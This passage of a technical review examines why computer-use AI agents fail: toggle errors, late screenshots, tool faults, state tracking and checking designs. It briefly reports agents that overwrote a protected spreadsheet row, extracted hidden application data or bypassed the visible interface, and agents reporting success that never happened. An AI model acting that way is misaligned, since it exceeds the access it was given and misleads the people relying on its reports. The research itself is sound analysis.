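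GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The other three models scored between 37.9% and 43.9%. Four annotators examined the records of the failed and partly completed attempts and marked every type of error they found.

In one attempt, the tree listed Word's "Layout" as a tab button, but the model specified an incompatible control type in its action. Of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, 24.6% contained an action the current interface did not support, such as one aimed at a control that did not exist.

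Other attempts went wrong because the model made a common or default choice. When a participant wanted to insert a comment in Word, the option was available under the "Home" tab, but the model went to the "Review" tab, the location given in Microsoft's instructions. A participant also asked for a 3D pie chart, and the agent picked the first, default pie chart, although the interface offered both 2D and 3D versions. When asked for custom margins, the agent sometimes chose "Normal" or "Narrow".

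Missing information probably didn't cause the pie chart error, since the request was for a 3D chart and the interface offered one. Better screenshots or a more detailed interface tree would probably not have helped, just as giving OS-Atlas a toggle's true position barely reduced its unnecessary clicks.

GPT-5 was the most successful model but made more of these habit errors than the others. The annotators found 102 attempts in which it relied on a learned procedure and 68 in which it fell back on a default, while the other four models averaged about 58 and 40. A model with more knowledge of Word may rely more on that knowledge. This is only a guess, and GPT-5's attempts came from live use, while the other models' attempts were reruns.

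Every model received the tree, so the study cannot show how much the tree helped. The success rates also depend on which tasks the eight participants chose to try. Kodandaram and colleagues report that some of the participants avoided sensitive tasks, such as banking, and stopped attempting some kinds of task after repeated failures.

### State errors among other failures

The newest measurement suggests that errors in changing and checking state are a minority of failures, at least for capable agents on websites. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. The agents filled shopping carts and saved videos or places, again using both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. In the "online" setting, they also received video from a camera the user wore, and the request or the scene could change while they worked.

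Six models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 86.1% with ordinary written instructions and 63.4% in the online setting. Four of the six together failed 807 runs across the benchmark's three settings. Chen and colleagues assigned a cause to 604 of these failures, 260 of which were in the online setting. A language model did most of the labelling, and a human reviewer took the cases it could not settle.

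| Cause of failure in the online setting | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linking: chose the wrong item on the website | 112 | 43.1% |
| Intent: pursued an unclear or outdated request | 91 | 35.0% |
| Perception: misread something in the video | 33 | 12.7% |
| State control: took an invalid action or failed to make the needed change | 21 | 8.1% |
| Verification: made an error in completing the task, such as undoing a correct result | 3 | 1.2% |

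State control and verification together account for 9.2% of failures. Because the tasks mostly involve choosing items, this is not an estimate of how often agents mishandle switches and sliders. The labelling also favours earlier causes, since each failure is labelled only with the first uncorrected error that contributed to it. For example, a run in which the agent picked the wrong product and then mishandled the cart counts as a linking failure.

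The share of failures that are state-control errors also depends on the model. The 9.2% figure excludes UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an older and smaller agent whose 598 labelled failures across the three settings were all state-control errors. With that model included, state control accounts for about half of the 1,263 labelled failures across all seven models.

State errors also matter more when an agent has to change something it has already set. In 149 online runs with the six main models, the website already met the original request when new information changed that request, so the agent had to update the website. The agents did so in 107 runs and failed in 42. Of the 26 failures with a labelled cause, eight were state-control errors. In some failed runs, an agent found the right replacement but left the old choice in place.

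## Checking whether an action worked

An agent that chooses the right control and value still has to check whether its action took effect. If the evidence it gets is late, partial or false, the agent can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing.

Control engineers call a system closed-loop if it measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply this idea to language-model agents. The standard formula for the correction is

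u = K × (r − y)

where r is the wanted value, y is the measured value, and K sets how strongly the system responds to the gap. A thermostat works this way, and so does the rule of pressing a toggle only when its state is wrong. An open-loop system acts without measuring, so nothing corrects its errors.

The y in the formula is a measurement, and it can be wrong. Even when it is right, the agent may ignore it. Wang and colleagues call this "feedback blindness", meaning that a model repeats its earlier plan without taking the latest tool result into account. Their paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

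### How a late screenshot reverses a correct change

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on automatic backups, which are off. The agent requests a click on the switch, followed immediately by a screenshot, but the application takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a click. The times below are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Backups are really | The model's evidence |
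|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | The program sends the click, and the tool returns "success" | off | The click went out |
| 0.05 | The program takes the screenshot | off | The switch looks off |
| 0.30 | The application turns backups on and redraws the switch | on | The same old screenshot |
| 4.00 | The model decides that the click failed, and the program clicks again | on | "Success" again |
| 4.05 | The program takes another screenshot | on | The switch looks on |
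| 4.30 | The application turns backups off | off | The same old screenshot |
| 8.00 | The model tells the user that backups are on | off | The switch looked on |

The tool's "success" message was accurate only in that the program had delivered both clicks. The model also read each screenshot correctly, but each one showed the switch as it was before the latest click.

With a lag of this kind, an agent that has to press the switch at all always leaves it in the wrong state. Let s(n) be the real state after n presses, either 0 or 1, and let d be the target state. After press n, the agent sees s(n − 1) and stops if it equals d. But the last press has already flipped the switch again, so the real state is 1 − d. Pressing once without checking would have worked, so bad feedback can be worse than none.

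Shao and colleagues found the same kind of lag in cua, an open-source framework for computer-use agents. Its tool reported success for key presses before the operating system had finished drawing the result, so the next observation still showed the old screen.

### Whether to press again

When a screenshot shows no change, either the press failed or the screenshot is out of date. Let f be the chance that a press fails, and q the chance that the next screenshot is out of date after a press that worked. If the switch looks unchanged, the probability that the press really failed is

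f / (f + (1 − f) × q)

Suppose that 5% of an agent's presses on a switch fail and that 10% of screenshots are taken too early to show a change. If the switch looks unchanged, the probability that the press failed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, so pressing again would undo a successful change about two times in three. If the agent instead waits two seconds and looks again, the chance of an outdated screenshot might fall to 0.5%. A switch that still looks unchanged would then mean a failed press about 91% of the time, and pressing again would make sense.

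The formula also implies that an agent with better aim should be slower to retry, because if it rarely misses, an unchanged screen is more likely to be out of date. A "success" message doesn't change these probabilities if the tool returns it whether or not the switch moved.

### A collection of 335 failures

Shao and colleagues studied how often the software between the model and the screen causes trouble. They collected about 2,000 issue reports (bug reports and questions posted on a project's page) from 40 open-source agents and filtered them down to 208 candidates. For reports that developers had closed, they looked for a fix or an acknowledgement of the fault. They turned the open reports into 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times.

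This confirmed 99 failures. The team then searched the other 39 applications for each mistake and reproduced every match they could, which brought the total to 335. They sorted these into 11 patterns by where in the agent's loop the first fault occurred.

| Stage | Pattern | Applications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Observation hallucination | 33% | An agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements |
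| Observing | Target grounding error | 38% | A tool rejected a control because something covered its centre, although other parts were free |
| Observing | State exposure gap | 18% | A tool always gave the screen size as 1920 × 1080, whatever the real size |
| Planning | Progress check failure | 65% | An agent kept typing into a field that had stopped responding |
| Planning | Escalation boundary failure | 5% | An agent kept acting on a "prove you are human" page until it ran out of steps |
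| Planning | Context budget overflow | 48% | A tool could pass on a web page four times longer than the model's input limit |
| Executing | Tool schema mismatch | 63% | A program crashed on "x=331 y=79" because it expected a comma |
| Executing | Parameter semantics error | 25% | A tool turned a 200-pixel scroll into a 500-pixel one |
| Executing | Missing execution preconditions | 33% | An agent sent commands to a terminal before opening it |
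| Feedback | Temporal feedback mismatch | 20% | A tool reported success before the screen had updated |
| Feedback | Lifecycle propagation failure | 58% | An agent kept clicking in a virtual desktop that had timed out |

The three observing patterns make up 26.3% of the failures. Shao and colleagues call their root cause "state representation", meaning that the tools give the model missing, wrong or outdated information. The planning and executing patterns make up 55.5%, and their root cause is "state transition", meaning that the program goes ahead with an invalid, premature or unproductive step. The remaining 18.2% are "synchronisation" failures, in which the feedback no longer matches the state of the software.

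Of the 40 applications, 36 had at least two of the patterns. Incorrect behaviour was involved in 86.6% of the failures, and in 119 cases, more than a third of the total, nothing crashed or stopped to reveal it. An administrator watching for error messages would have missed these cases.

Late feedback of the kind in the backup example is rare in this collection. It accounts for 11 of the 335 failures, an average of 1.38 in each of the eight applications affected. Missing progress checks account for about 80. The count for late feedback may be too low, since timing faults tend to be intermittent and the team excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment.

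The percentages describe this collection of faults, not how often an agent fails in use. The 99 original cases come from problems that somebody noticed and reported, so silent faults are probably underrepresented. The other 236 were found by searching for the same mistakes elsewhere, so they could not reveal new kinds of fault. All 40 applications are open-source, and 63% are less than a year old. Commercial products may have better checks or different faults.

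### Software faults that look like poor judgement

An agent called computer_use_ootb needed to choose an option from a dropdown labelled "Numbers Covered". It opened the list, but taking a screenshot closed it before the agent could choose anything. The agent reopened the list, the next screenshot closed it, and this repeated indefinitely.

In another case, a user asked UI-TARS-desktop to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but left a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. It could type the message because nothing covered the text field, but the status window covered the "send" button and received the click, so the message was never sent. The screenshot showed the button but not which window would receive a click there.

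A third agent, desktop-agent, pressed Escape to close a dialog that had failed. Another part of the same program monitored the Escape key as the user's signal to stop. It could not distinguish the agent's key press from the user's, so the agent shut itself down.

In the WhatsApp and Escape cases, the model pressed a sensible button or key, but the surrounding software sent the press to the wrong place. Some apparent lapses of common sense are therefore faults in the tools, and a better model might fail in the same way.

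The dropdown case is harder to assign to either the tools or the model. The screenshot tool caused the problem, but a person who saw the list close ten times would probably have tried the keyboard by then. Shao and colleagues class the loop as a missing check in the program, which should have detected that nothing was changing. It would be just as reasonable to blame the model for missing this. Progress check failures are a large group, so the choice affects how much of the collection counts as a fault in the tools.

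The study also can't show what share of all agent errors comes from the tools, because the team collected only tool faults. Models clearly make some errors that bad feedback doesn't cause, such as the bias towards pressing in the toggle benchmark, which gave them no feedback.

### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic warns in its current documentation that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results", but gives no figure for how often this happens.

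The suggested fix is for developers to add an instruction to the prompt telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what it shows and whether the step succeeded, try again if it didn't, and move on only after confirming that it did. An earlier version from Anthropic told Claude to show its thinking with a phrase such as "I have evaluated step X". The new wording seems better, since a model can write that it has evaluated a step without mentioning anything on the screen.

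"Try again" is good advice for a page that failed to load but risky for a toggle. In the backup example, the model followed the instruction almost exactly. It took a screenshot after the click, saw that the switch appeared to be off and clicked again, which turned backups off. A safer instruction for toggles, and for buttons such as "Send" or "Pay", would be to wait and take a second screenshot before pressing again.

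Anthropic also describes checks that belong in the developer's program. If a batch of actions doesn't end with a screenshot, the program can attach one to the last result so Claude always sees the current screen. If an action in a batch fails, the program should skip the rest and tell Claude which actions were skipped. Otherwise, after a failed click on a text field, the next action might type the text somewhere else.

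That rule helps only if the program knows about the failure, and a click that lands beside the text field normally raises no error.

Checking also costs money. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text or image data that developers pay for. A 50-step task with a screenshot after each step would use 50,000 to 90,000 tokens on new screenshots, plus more for sending earlier ones again. This gives developers a reason to let agents take several actions between screenshots.

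### Looking again after an action

A postcondition check inspects the software again after an action to confirm that the intended change happened. It works best if the agent decides beforehand what it should see. Before turning on backups, for example, the agent can note that the switch is off and should be on after the click. The program or the model then compares the new state with the expected one. Models can be trained to predict the effects of actions, as a later section explains.

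If the result matches what the agent expected, it can go on. If nothing has changed, it should wait and look again before repeating the click. If something else has happened, such as a password dialog appearing, repeating the click would be pointless and the agent needs a new plan.

The check has to use evidence of the change itself. A helper in Skyvern, a web agent that Shao and colleagues examined in a separate test, shows what happens without it. The helper performs an action on a web page and immediately returns a result marked "completed", without looking at the page again. The rest of the program then receives "completed" whether the page changed or not. (An agent that passes such a result on to the user makes a false report, which is the subject of a later section.)

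Where the accessibility tree gives a toggle's state, an ordinary program can compare states with less computation than a model reading a screenshot. The comparison is necessary because a new observation alone does not show that the action worked. Among agents that read only the structure of a page, failures were concentrated in the planning stage, where the agents treated a fresh copy of the page as evidence of progress.

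### Waiting until the screen settles

The simplest way to avoid taking a screenshot too early is to pause after every click, as Anthropic's sample code does. A fixed pause wastes time on fast applications and may be too short for slow ones. The program can instead take screenshots repeatedly until two in a row match.

That test can also fail. In the backup example, screenshots at 0.05 and 0.15 seconds would match because the application had not yet begun to redraw the switch. On a page with a video or a blinking cursor, two screenshots may never match. It is safer to wait for the specific change the agent expects, with a time limit in case it never comes. If the time runs out, the program should report that it could not confirm the change, which is more useful to the model than "success".

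Some delays don't show on the screen. A website may move a switch as soon as the agent presses it and save the setting a moment later. If the save fails, the switch may go back to its old position after the agent has left the page. For important settings, the agent should reload the page before checking.

### Detecting loops

A program can also keep a record of recent actions and intervene when the agent repeats itself. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents monitor themselves for repetition, such as structurally identical actions over many steps. Shao and colleagues suggest comparing consecutive results and changing strategy if neither the screen nor the errors change.

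Comparing screens would stop the agent that kept typing into a field that didn't respond, because nothing on the screen changed. It could miss OS-Atlas switching Wi-Fi off and on, because each press had an effect. Counting identical actions would catch both loops, but it would also interrupt an agent that was correctly pressing "plus" five times to book for six guests, or scrolling down a long page. A better detector would check both the action and its effect, and would treat a return to an earlier state as a warning sign.

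Once the program finds a loop, it can tell the model that its last three presses achieved nothing and ask for a different approach. If the new approach also fails, the program can stop and ask the user.

A cap on the number of rounds is only a last resort. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds by default, which limits the cost of a loop but doesn't repair its effects.

### Finding missing checks in the code

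Many of these safeguards are visible in an agent's source code, so a developer can look for missing ones before anyone uses the agent. Shao and colleagues built a static checker, a program that examines code without running it. It searches for places where the code captures the screen, calls the model, carries out an action or handles a result. It then looks near each one for the matching safeguard, such as a limit on retries or another check of the screen after a click, and issues a warning if it finds none.

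The team tested the checker on 20 further applications, in which they had separately confirmed 112 defects. The checker reported 150 defects, 86 of which were among the 112. Its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was therefore 57.3%, and its recall (the share of the known defects it found) was 76.8%.

A developer using the checker would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every four real defects. That may be acceptable for a review before release, but a clean result would not prove that an agent is safe, since the checker missed 26 of the known defects. It was weaker at finding missing progress checks, because the code that should stop a loop is often in a different file from the code that repeats the action. This is a significant gap because loops are the most widespread pattern in the main study.

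In Skyvern, the checker correctly flagged the helper that returns "completed" without checking whether the action worked. It also raised a false alarm about a 0.3-second pause after an Escape key press, apparently treating it as a blind wait. The pause is part of a recovery routine that returns control to the model if the next attempt fails.

### Finding the screens where runs fail

Checking after every action is slow and costly, so it would help to know where failures are most likely. To find out, *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) groups screens by their role in a task, so that the pages for two different hotels count as the same state. It then combines many recorded runs into one map of states and the steps between them, and counts how often agents fail at each.

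The steps matter as well as the states. Suppose a task requires two actions on a search page before moving to the results. One agent may move on after the first action, while another takes both actions but stays on the search page. These different errors could produce identical overall scores.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to eight agents on three phone apps and three websites. On average, 60.4% of failures occurred in 20% of the states. Much of this concentration may reflect where agents spend their time. In the three tasks for which the paper gives figures, the busiest quarter of states accounted for an average of 52% of all interactions. The maps were also small, with between 7 and 17 states, so 20% means only one to three kinds of screen.

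The team also sorted failures by type, and in 27.3% of them the agent missed a change that had already happened or wrongly assumed that no further action was needed, so it repeated or skipped a step. These tests used recorded tasks, in which the next screenshot comes from the recording whatever the agent does, so a slow response to the agent's click can't explain the errors. This suggests that models miss changes even when the screenshot is up to date, and that better tools alone would not solve the problem. The paper doesn't give the number of failures behind the percentage.

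To test whether the map was useful, Zhang and colleagues gave agents extra help at the states where they often failed. A small helper model assessed the effect of the last action, whether the screen showed that the task was complete, and what had gone wrong in similar situations before, then suggested the next step. This raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points on average, but intervening at every state lowered it by 3.2 points.

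The first result used some of the same runs to find the weak spots and to test the help. With separate runs, the average gain was 1.88 points. Of 36 combinations of agent and task, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and 3 got worse.

The 3.2-point fall is not evidence that checking everywhere does harm, because the helper did more than check. Its suggestion replaced the user's goal as the agent's main instruction, with the original goal kept only as background. A weak helper could easily mislead an agent that was doing well. Checking only whether a switch has moved carries much less risk.

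A company could use the same approach on its own agents without building a full map. If its logs showed that most failures happened on one settings page, it could add a longer wait and a postcondition check there, or replace the toggle press with a command that sets the state directly.

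## Keeping track of state that is not on the screen

Checking the software again helps an agent only if the software still shows the information the agent needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to silence notifications during a screen recording and then restore the original settings. Email and chat notifications are on at the start, and calendar notifications are already off. Once the agent has switched off the first two, the settings page shows all three as off, so the agent can't determine from a new screenshot which ones to turn back on.

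The agent needs state tracking, which is keeping a correct record of how things stand after a series of changes. This record matters most for hidden state, which is any fact about the software that is relevant to the task but not visible in the current observation. The old notification settings are hidden because the agent has overwritten them. More often, the hidden information still exists on another page, in a closed file, or in an email the agent read 200 steps ago.

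### Odd and even presses

The simplest hidden state to track is a single toggle. An even number of presses returns it to its starting state. An agent that knows the starting state therefore only needs to remember whether it has pressed the toggle an odd or even number of times, but miscounting a single press makes its record wrong.

Suppose the agent misrecords each press with probability e, for example by counting a press that missed the switch. Let w(n) be the probability that its record is wrong after n presses. The record will be wrong after the next press if it was already wrong and the agent records the press correctly, or if it was right and the agent misrecords the press:

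w(n + 1) = w(n) × (1 − e) + (1 − w(n)) × e

This rearranges to 1 − 2w(n + 1) = (1 − 2e) × (1 − 2w(n)), so each press multiplies 1 − 2w by the same factor. The agent knows the starting state, so w(0) = 0 and

w(n) = (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With e = 2%, the record is wrong about 17% of the time after 10 presses and 43.5% of the time after 50. The figure never passes 50%, the error rate of a random guess, because a second miscount cancels the first.

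Looking at the switch again removes all of the accumulated error and leaves only the chance of misreading it. Even an agent that misreads 5% of switches should trust a fresh look over its own count after three presses, when the count is wrong 5.8% of the time. (The screenshot has to be up to date, of course.)

Set-to-state commands don't have this problem, because the current state depends only on the latest one. An agent that writes down the wrong value 2% of the time will have a wrong record 2% of the time, whether it has sent one command or fifty.

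### Why counting is hard for a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. If the input lists 1,000 presses of a toggle and the average weights them equally, each press contributes a thousandth of the result, even though removing any one of them would reverse the toggle's final state.

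Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that attention cannot model repeating, odd-even patterns like this one unless the number of layers or attention units grows with the length of the input. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe the difficulty as a loss of confidence, with the transformer's answer getting closer to a coin toss as the input gets longer. But they also constructed a transformer that answers the odd-even question with perfect accuracy, and showed that layer normalisation, a common component, can restore the lost confidence. Their construction proves that such a network exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

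In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found that common state-space models have limits in tracking state similar to those of transformers, even though they pass a running state from one input to the next. They also found that a small change to the design removes these limits.

The odd-even question is also one of the easier parts of state tracking. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies sequences of rearrangements, like the shuffling of cups in a game where the player follows a hidden ball. It describes a method in which the model first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers, and then computes the rest of the arrangement separately.

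*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four kinds, from easiest to hardest. Its examples are from programming, and the last column of this table adds equivalent examples for interfaces.

| Kind of update | In a program | In an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | x is 4 and never changes | An account number |
| Overwritten with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Choosing "Monthly" from a dropdown |
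| Changed relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | Pressing a toggle or a plus button |
| Exchanged with another value | x and y swap | Swapping two items in a list |

Set-to-state commands belong with the overwritten values, and the difference between them and toggle presses matters in the theory. A transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision cannot track toggle-like updates at every length. An idealised transformer, whose precision grows slowly with the input, can track them but probably cannot track every sequence of swaps. (The "probably" rests on a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory.)

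The paper also introduces a test called StateBench. Each problem gives the model several variables with starting values, then between 8 and 64,000 updates, and asks for the final values. Each problem comes in four versions, one for each kind of update. All four versions have the same number of variables and the updates in the same positions.

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well when the updates stated a value. When the updates depended on old values or swapped them, all four fell to chance at problem lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. So even recent models track long series of toggle-like changes less reliably than long series of set-to-state commands. But these problems are far longer than any series of changes an agent is likely to make to one switch.

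Open models also did much better when the updates followed the layout of an established long-text test than when the same updates appeared as changes to named spreadsheet cells. An agent's history mixes clicks, screenshots and notes, so it may be harder to follow than either format.

The theory applies when a model has to work out the current state from a long series of changes, without looking at it or writing anything down. None of this explains why an agent presses a switch that is plainly in the right position, because reading a visible switch takes no memory and the toggle benchmark involved no earlier presses to count.

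### Writing the state down

A model can write down the state after each press (on, off, on) instead of doing the whole count in one pass. Each new state then depends only on the previous one and the next press, so each step is easy however long the series is. Reasoning models can do this because they generate working text before they answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much this helps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The model had to look up the words it received and add their numbers to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15, the new total is 25. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and as with a toggle, each new value depends on the old one.

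When the models had to answer immediately, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six words at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, managed more than 100. The largest number of words that each reasoning model could add up with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Adding numbers and counting presses are fairly easy tests, because a model can split either task into groups and combine the results. Reasoning hasn't removed the limit altogether, since the models whose accuracy fell to chance on StateBench's harder problems were reasoning models.

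### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A written record can contain errors. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the new total without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Even a small, constant error rate would eventually spoil most runs, because the chance of at least one error grows with each step. Here the error rate also rose as the runs went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns wrong.

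To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the models got the new turn wrong.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Making the models larger did not help.

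The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers, or because the program removes their old working text before each turn, leaving less for them to imitate. For models that don't reason, removing earlier turns reduced the effect of earlier errors, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

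The running total is an artificial task, and the models date from 2025. The team also reports self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on online shopping. A computer-use agent that wrongly notes "the alarm is now on" could therefore be mistaken about the alarm and also more likely to make an error in its next note.

But an agent can't simply delete its history. In the notification example, the early turns hold the only record of which switches were on. It would be better to copy such facts into a short separate list, check them against the screen while they are still visible, and then discard the rest of the history.

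### Facts that an agent forgets

An agent can also lose track of a fact that it recorded correctly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens. In a memory limitation, the history grows too long and the program cuts or summarises the part that held the fact. In what they call catastrophic forgetting, the fact is still in the model's input but the model no longer acts on it. In one of their examples, a shopping agent filters for new products, visits many pages, and then puts a "Renewed" one in the cart.

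A larger input limit would help only if the problem is limited memory. If the model overlooks a rule that is still in its input, the program can repeat the rule just before the step where it matters.

The team tested variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, collecting more than 3,100 runs. They made tasks longer by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. As tasks grew longer, success usually declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came earlier on websites than on operating systems or databases. Some of the drop would occur even if the agents forgot nothing, because a joined task fails if any part fails.

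The paper names planning errors and forgetting as the dominant problems in long tasks, but its figures support this better for planning errors than for forgetting. Forgetting, memory limitations and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% are planning errors, misunderstood instructions, disturbances in the environment, and early mistakes that spread through later steps.

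These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its labels matched one human annotator's more closely than two human experts' labels matched each other. The model's labels may therefore reflect some of that annotator's habits.

### Long tasks on a desktop

Some hidden facts were never in the agent's record. For example, a phone's battery saver might block background syncing, so pressing the sync switch does nothing until the agent finds and turns off the battery saver. To discover this, the agent has to suspect that something not shown on the screen is causing the problem.

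*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on work that involves many such facts. The median time for a skilled person to complete one of its 108 tasks is about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The agents use ordinary desktop software and copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. After each task, a program checks the state of the files and services against an average of about 27 checkpoints.

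The test has two main scores. The full-completion score counts only tasks that the agent finished correctly, while the partial score also gives credit for checkpoints met in unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. On OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the original short tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completes 83.5%, compared with 20.6% on this test.

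The models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared by task length completed any of the tasks that take more than 163 minutes. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models probably score higher.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the policy, finding the right amount among messy receipts, matching it to a bank statement, and recovering employee details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but lost the exact daily allowance and attachment details before submitting the claim.

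In another task, the agent adds approved purchases to a workbook while colleagues send chat messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the workbook's structure intact but missed one colleague's approval.

XLANG Lab concludes that the agents can handle basic controls and code but lose track of constraints and hidden facts. It attributes this partly to the agents keeping early findings only in their compressed reasoning, where details disappear over hundreds of steps. The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing their own mistakes.

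The individual runs support this account more clearly than the scores do. XLANG Lab identifies four weak areas: inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicting information, and adapting to changes. GPT-5.5's partial score was 50.6% on tasks with many items and 51.4% on tasks with conflicting information, both slightly above its overall score of 49.5%. It scored much lower, 37.5%, on tasks that involve following a tutorial.

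XLANG Lab audited three models' runs to check whether each difficulty actually stopped the agent. The audit is stronger evidence about causes than the scores, because most difficulties overlap and an agent may fail before it reaches the one in question. Hidden facts are only part of the problem, though. Some tasks that people find easy were hard for the agents because a pop-up kept moving or because the agent had to judge the result of a video edit.

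### Reading the files instead of the screen

Sometimes the best way for an agent to check hidden state is to read it with code instead of relying on the screen. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and the two look identical in a screenshot. A short program can read the cell's contents and tell which it is.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around this idea. Its main model uses code to read and change the files, databases and page structures that hold the task's data. It never operates the screen itself, but calls a second agent to do so when code can't do the job. It called the second agent in 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks.

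For long tasks, StateAct also keeps a checklist outside the conversation and shows it to the model at every turn, so the plan isn't lost when the program summarises old messages. Separate agents handle smaller jobs and send back short reports, which keeps their screenshots and false starts out of the main history.

The next table compares Claude Opus 4.8 in a standard screen-based set-up with the same model in StateAct.

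| Test and measure | Standard set-up | StateAct |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, full completion | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6% | 26.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, cost per task | about $72 | about $7.80 |

The gain is negligible on short tasks and larger on long ones, as expected if the method mainly helps with hidden state. (The 77.3% is for the same model that scored 83.5% above, so the set-up alone can shift a score by several points.) The fall in cost is the most striking result. The gain in full completion is about seven tasks out of 108, and some of it could be luck.

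Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| No checklist or summaries | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| No final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Main model operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |

Working through code made the largest difference. The contribution of the memory is harder to judge. Removing the checklist and summaries lowered the score by 2.9 points, but random variation between runs may be just as large. In a further experiment, the team let StateAct's helper agents call helpers of their own. The helpers did so in only 7 of the 108 tasks, yet the partial score fell by about four points, which such a small change in behaviour can hardly explain.

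Code alone was not enough either, as a version with only a command line had a partial score of 45.9%, below the standard set-up. Some hidden facts are known only to the user, and StateAct never asks the user anything, so it completed none of the six tasks in which the agent may need to ask.

Before StateAct finishes, a separate check inspects the saved result without seeing the main model's account of its work. In one calendar task, the check found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a downloaded copy contained them all. It was much worse at noticing wrong values, and it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. According to the team, the checker tends to interpret the source material the same way the main model does, and so reaches the same wrong answer.

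Direct access also carries risks that these scores don't measure, and *OSWorld 2.0* treats some of the same behaviour as a safety concern. In 216 runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%, often after meeting an obstacle. A program that edits a settings file directly also skips any warning that the settings page would have shown.

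### A record that only a check can change

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the state in an explicit record with three parts: what the task still requires, useful values such as file names and web addresses, and the evidence for what the agent has already done. Each requirement starts as "pending". One component chooses the next goal and another acts on it, but only a verifier can mark it as complete, after finding evidence in a file, a web address, a program's settings or the screen. The verifier can also undo that if new evidence contradicts it.

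In one task, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The export seemed to work, but the verifier found no image file and left the requirement pending. The agent then extracted the image another way, and the system moved on to setting the wallpaper only after the verifier found the file.

In the notification example, the agent would need to record only three settings: email on, chat on, calendar off. It would have to do this before the first press, because the screen no longer shows the original settings once the switches change. StructAgent's record has a place for such values, but the system still has to recognise in advance that they will matter.

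The reported gains on OSWorld-Verified are large for weaker models. The team also ran three other agent frameworks with the two Qwen models under matched conditions.

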